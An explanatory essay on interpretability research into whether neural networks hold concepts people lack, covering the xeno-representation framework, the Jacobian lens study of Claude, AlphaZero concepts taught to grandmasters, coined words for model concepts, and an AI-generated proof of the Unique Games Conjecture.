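Most of the concepts researchers report finding in networks are familiar, such as bridges, introns and threats to a chess king. Pierucci and colleagues ask whether this is because networks mostly have familiar concepts or because researchers use methods that search for them. They compare the puzzle to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen extraterrestrials when there are so many places they could live. A network could organise its activations in a vast number of ways, yet the ones researchers describe keep resembling human concepts.

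This is at least partly because many of the methods can find only concepts that researchers name or illustrate in advance. Even methods that start without a list favour familiar results, because researchers usually judge what the methods find by whether people can label it. For example, on the 14-point scale that Anthropic's researchers used to rate neurons and features, a perfectly regular non-human feature could have scored 0, the same as noise.

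The published record is therefore a biased sample, but knowing this does not tell us what is missing. The bias is less of a concern for the 2026 neuron studies, which started from neurons instead of concepts and could describe most of the neurons they examined. However, when a description is rough, it can be hard to see how poorly it fits the neuron.

### The part that people cannot interpret

Pierucci and colleagues use M for all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for those that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. What remains is

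X = M \ H

where the backslash means "without". They call the members of X xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign". A human concept that the model lacks belongs to none of the three.

Much depends on what counts as describing a representation "adequately". For example, "references to coffee" describes the "coff" feature badly, but "words containing *coff*" describes it well. A representation can therefore move from X to H when somebody thinks of a better description, even though the model hasn't changed.

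Pierucci and colleagues show how much room there is for X by comparing the number of possible distinctions with the number of possible descriptions. A layer of ten neurons that can each be only on or off has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Any selection of those states counts as a property, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ properties, a number with 309 digits. People could describe only a tiny share of them in a sentence each. If activations can take any value on a continuous scale, some properties have no finite description.

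By the same kind of counting, a duckling is as similar to a swan as another swan is. This counting applies equally to a brain, so it can't show that networks have concepts people lack. Pierucci and colleagues accept that most of these properties are arbitrary and that a trained network uses very few of them. Experiments are needed to find out which ones it uses.

### Pointing without explaining

In the proposed experiments, researchers would first find a structure that recurs in many contexts and has regular effects when changed, and only then try to describe what it represents. If every description stays weak or keeps changing, the structure is a candidate for a concept with no human word.

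Pierucci and colleagues add three safeguards. Pushing activations in any direction can disrupt a model, so researchers should compare the effect of a candidate direction with the effects of equally large pushes in random directions. They should look for candidates in one set of data and test them in another, because a search through thousands of structures will turn up some striking effects by chance. When they remove a structure, they should justify what they replace it with, since an activation of zero may not mean that the concept is absent.

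One imagined candidate for a concept with no human word is a feature that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music (where the harmony avoids the expected ending), an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture in which the object noticed first turns out to be background. "An expectation that is later revised" describes all five, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact. Researchers could test this with other revised expectations, such as a weather forecast that changes overnight. If the feature became active for some of these cases but stayed inactive for others, the human description would be too broad.

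This research programme has not produced results yet. Pierucci and colleagues ran no experiments and invented all their examples of xeno-representations. One example, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a certain letter. They admit that people could describe an echoid completely once they had found it.

Non-human concepts might be more likely to form when AI systems learn to communicate with each other. In 2017 Satwik Kottur and colleagues trained pairs of AI agents to solve a task by sending each other symbols. The agents did almost perfectly, using codes that people found hard to interpret. This kind of training rewards whatever helps the partner, whether or not people can read it. But an unreadable code can still carry familiar content, as an encrypted shopping list does.

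### Words that a model is disposed to say

A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, lets researchers measure how much of a language model's activity is connected with words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. For each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction that makes the model more likely to produce it, immediately or later in the text.

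The method starts with a small nudge to the activations at one layer. The nudge changes the activations in the final layer, both at the same place in the text and at later places. The researchers calculate these changes for 1,000 passages and average them:

J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ ÷ ∂h_ℓ,t)

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector of activations in layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final layer's vector at position t or any later position t′. The symbol ∂ stands for a tiny change. The result, J_ℓ, is a table that converts activations in layer ℓ into their average effect on the final layer. To read a particular activation vector, the researchers apply this table and then the model's own last step:

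lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ × h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the vector, W_U turns it into one score per vocabulary item, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. If, on average, raising the first by 1 raises the score for "spider" by 3 and raising the second by 1 lowers the score by 1, the direction for "spider" is (3, −1). Activations of 2 and 1 give "spider" a score of (3 × 2) − (1 × 1) = 5, leaving out the rescaling. Averaging over many passages picks out activity that generally prepares the model to output "spider", rather than activity that happened to lead to the word in one sentence.

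The directions affect more than the next word. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the team replaced the "spider" component with one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer for 70% of 50 similar questions.

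Yet these directions account for only a small share of the model's activity. In the middle layers, about 25 are typically active at once, and together they explain at most 10% of the variation in the activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain.

To find out what Claude can do without its word directions, the team removed the ten most active ones at each position, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words it was about to say. Even with the widest band, Claude did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging grammar and sentiment, and finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero, and it did worse than Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translation, summaries and sonnets.

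Removing the word directions also sharply lowered Claude's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. This qualifies Anthropic's plain-language summary, which lists recalling simple facts, along with fluent speech and correct grammar, among the things that do not involve those directions.

### Outside the words

The lens measures what the model is disposed to say, and a model can use a human concept without being about to mention it. The lens results therefore don't show that at least 90% of Claude's activity is non-human.

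Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for the word "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Whatever keeps the text in Spanish therefore doesn't depend on the direction for the word "Spanish", even though Spanish is a human concept.

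In another test, Claude continued a text whose lines were about the same length, and it broke its own lines in roughly the right places. No numbers appeared in the lens while it read the text. When the team asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared and Claude answered correctly. Claude had evidently been tracking line length before the question, in a form that it did not use for speaking.

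The team also examined features from sparse autoencoders. In the middle layers, at most about 15% of them were closely tied to a few words without simply triggering the next word. The features with the weakest ties to words mostly tracked grammar and bookkeeping. One responds to the variable in a program loop that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in a citation, and a third to section headings in academic papers. Programmers and editors have concepts for all of these.

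Some human concepts are also missing from the lens's output because Claude's vocabulary breaks their words into pieces. "Photosynthesis", for example, has no direction of its own, so the lens shows only "phot".

A readable list of words also does not prove that a concept is human. The lens can output only items from the vocabulary, so a non-human concept would have to appear as a list of existing words, if it appeared at all. Gurnee and colleagues report that in some places they cannot make sense of the top words. They do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a single-word name, or something real that they don't recognise. These readings would be a reasonable place to try the tests that Pierucci and colleagues propose.

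### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

One way to show that a network has a useful concept people lack is to teach them the concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned without human games, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).

They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, which means an expected score of about 61% against the weaker one, so the disagreements probably involved ideas that AlphaZero learned late. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. They looked for a direction v in the network's activations along which the preferred line always scored at least as high:

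v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations at matching points in the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying the entries in pairs and adding the results. Of the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to involve few neurons. For concepts about avoiding something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality.

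This produced many candidate concepts, some familiar and some useful in only one position. To test whether a concept could be taught, the team found an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating it. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. A student trained this way improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.

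A second filter tested for novelty. The team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a candidate only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the activations for AlphaZero's games than from those for human games, however many components they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

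The novelty filter is weaker than it sounds because all the activations came from AlphaZero's network. The comparison shows which patterns arise in the games, not what the human players were thinking. A grandmaster may know an idea well but seldom get a chance to use it.

Four grandmasters then took part, three of them rated between 2700 and 2800, which puts them among the best players in the world. Each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles without help. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's main line of play, and finally they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The percentages that Schut and colleagues report correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

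| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which made a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's lines, and two of four new ones afterwards.

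The teaching did not work for another concept, which involved preferring space and active pieces to winning back material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle at the start but missed it in a new puzzle at the end.

### What the improvement could mean

All four players improved, though one improved by only a single puzzle. Their combined score rose from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The study had no control group, and the final puzzles may have been easier, since they were different from the initial ones. The players may also have picked up a general hint, such as that AlphaZero often plays a quiet move instead of an obvious capture. That would have raised their scores even if they had learned no particular concept.

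The team had already used the right control on the student networks. They could have applied it to people by showing other grandmasters AlphaZero's lines in randomly chosen positions, then giving them the same final puzzles. If the players who studied a concept did better than this group, they would have learned something more specific than AlphaZero's style. Because each player got so few puzzles, detecting the difference would take many more than four players.

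The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the final stage they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, and this counted as wrong. Schut and colleagues think the players may have fallen back on strategies they knew better.

It is also unclear how new the concepts were. When the team looked for links with named chess concepts, they found that the one about restricting the opponent was related to space and recapturing. They also point out that provoking a pawn move with a bishop is an old idea. They suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in ways that go against human rules of thumb, such as keeping the king safe. If so, the players may have learned when to break a rule, which is valuable but differs from learning a concept that nobody had. Eye doctors who learned to tell men's retinas from women's also used familiar signs.

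The study also doesn't estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because its two filters kept only concepts that a student network could learn from examples.

### New words

The grandmasters learned these unnamed concepts from examples. Hewitt and colleagues describe the concepts as alien but learnable, though they use "alien" more loosely than Ayonrinde and Jaburi do. Hewitt and colleagues think that machine concepts need names, and that people should invent new words for them.

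They argue that people coin a word when explaining an idea each time would be tedious. Someone could describe a house without the word "house", but would then find it hard to talk about houseboats and courthouses. A good word is also general enough to use often and specific enough to be informative. Complete accounts of a network's calculations are too specific to use often, and remarks such as "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" are too broad to tell us much about what it will do.

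Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long description in existing words may always be possible, but argue that it would be too cumbersome to build on. That is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it leaves open whether networks have concepts that no description could capture. They also accept that naming a concept does not mean understanding it. A name can mislead by suggesting that there is a single thing to understand. Chemists used the word "phlogiston" for about a century for a substance that doesn't exist. Naming sparse-autoencoder features carries a similar risk, because many of them disappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder.

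Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model. Such a model converts each word into a vector before processing it, so they gave each new word its own vector and trained only those vectors. Two of the words taught the model human concepts. One let users control the length of an answer, and the other made answers more varied. A third word stood for the model's own standard of a good answer. People could use it in a prompt and study the answers to learn what that standard was.

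In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt, Kim and others taught a model new words for things such as flattery and wrong answers, then asked it what the words meant. The model defined the word for wrong answers as a lack of complete, coherent or meaningful answers. The researchers checked such definitions by putting them in a prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether the model behaved the same way. Some of the model's synonyms produced the behaviour even though a human reader would see no connection, which shows that a model can respond to an ordinary word in ways that people would not expect. But people had chosen the behaviours, so the new words stood for concepts that people already had.

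### A new construction in an old language

Pierucci and colleagues ask whether people will continue to understand what AI discovers, or will increasingly be able to check results before they understand them. Mathematics is a good place to study this question, because a proof can be checked line by line even if nobody sees why it works.

In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which one colours a set of points, and each link between two points specifies which colour at one end goes with each colour at the other. Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the links can be satisfied from those in which almost none can. (NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody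 knows a fast general method.) Scott Aaronson reports in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The construction was new to the experts but could be expressed in existing mathematical language. OpenAI also released a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean accepts a new object only if its definition is built from objects Lean already has, so anyone who knows the existing mathematics can in principle work through the definition. Moshkovitz could also compare the construction with earlier ones, which takes more than checking the steps. The case is encouraging for those who expect that people can learn what machines discover.

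However, it is weak evidence about what happens inside the system. The system had to produce a proof that people or a proof checker could read. If it also relied on distinctions that nobody could express, they would not appear in the proof. Researchers would have to examine its activations while it worked to find out whether it used any.

### After the lesson

By Freiesleben's definition, a concept becomes human as soon as one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively. A concept that people learn from a machine therefore becomes human, despite its non-human origin. Non-human concepts are awkward to document because fully explaining one in print would make it human. The available examples will be either concepts that used to be non-human or parts of a network that nobody has managed to explain.

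The grandmasters may have met only half of the definition. They used what they had learned at least some of the time, but the study did not test whether they could teach it to someone else. A follow-up study could ask each grandmaster to write an explanation for another strong player, without AlphaZero's lines, and test whether that player improved on the same puzzles.

Even then, the player might have learned a neighbouring concept instead of AlphaZero's own. The best final score was 7 out of 12, so the two could still differ considerably. A child who calls every four-legged animal a dog has learned something from adults' use of the word, and will be right whenever the animal is a dog. To tell whether a grandmaster shares AlphaZero's concept, researchers would need positions where that concept and the most similar human idea lead to different moves.
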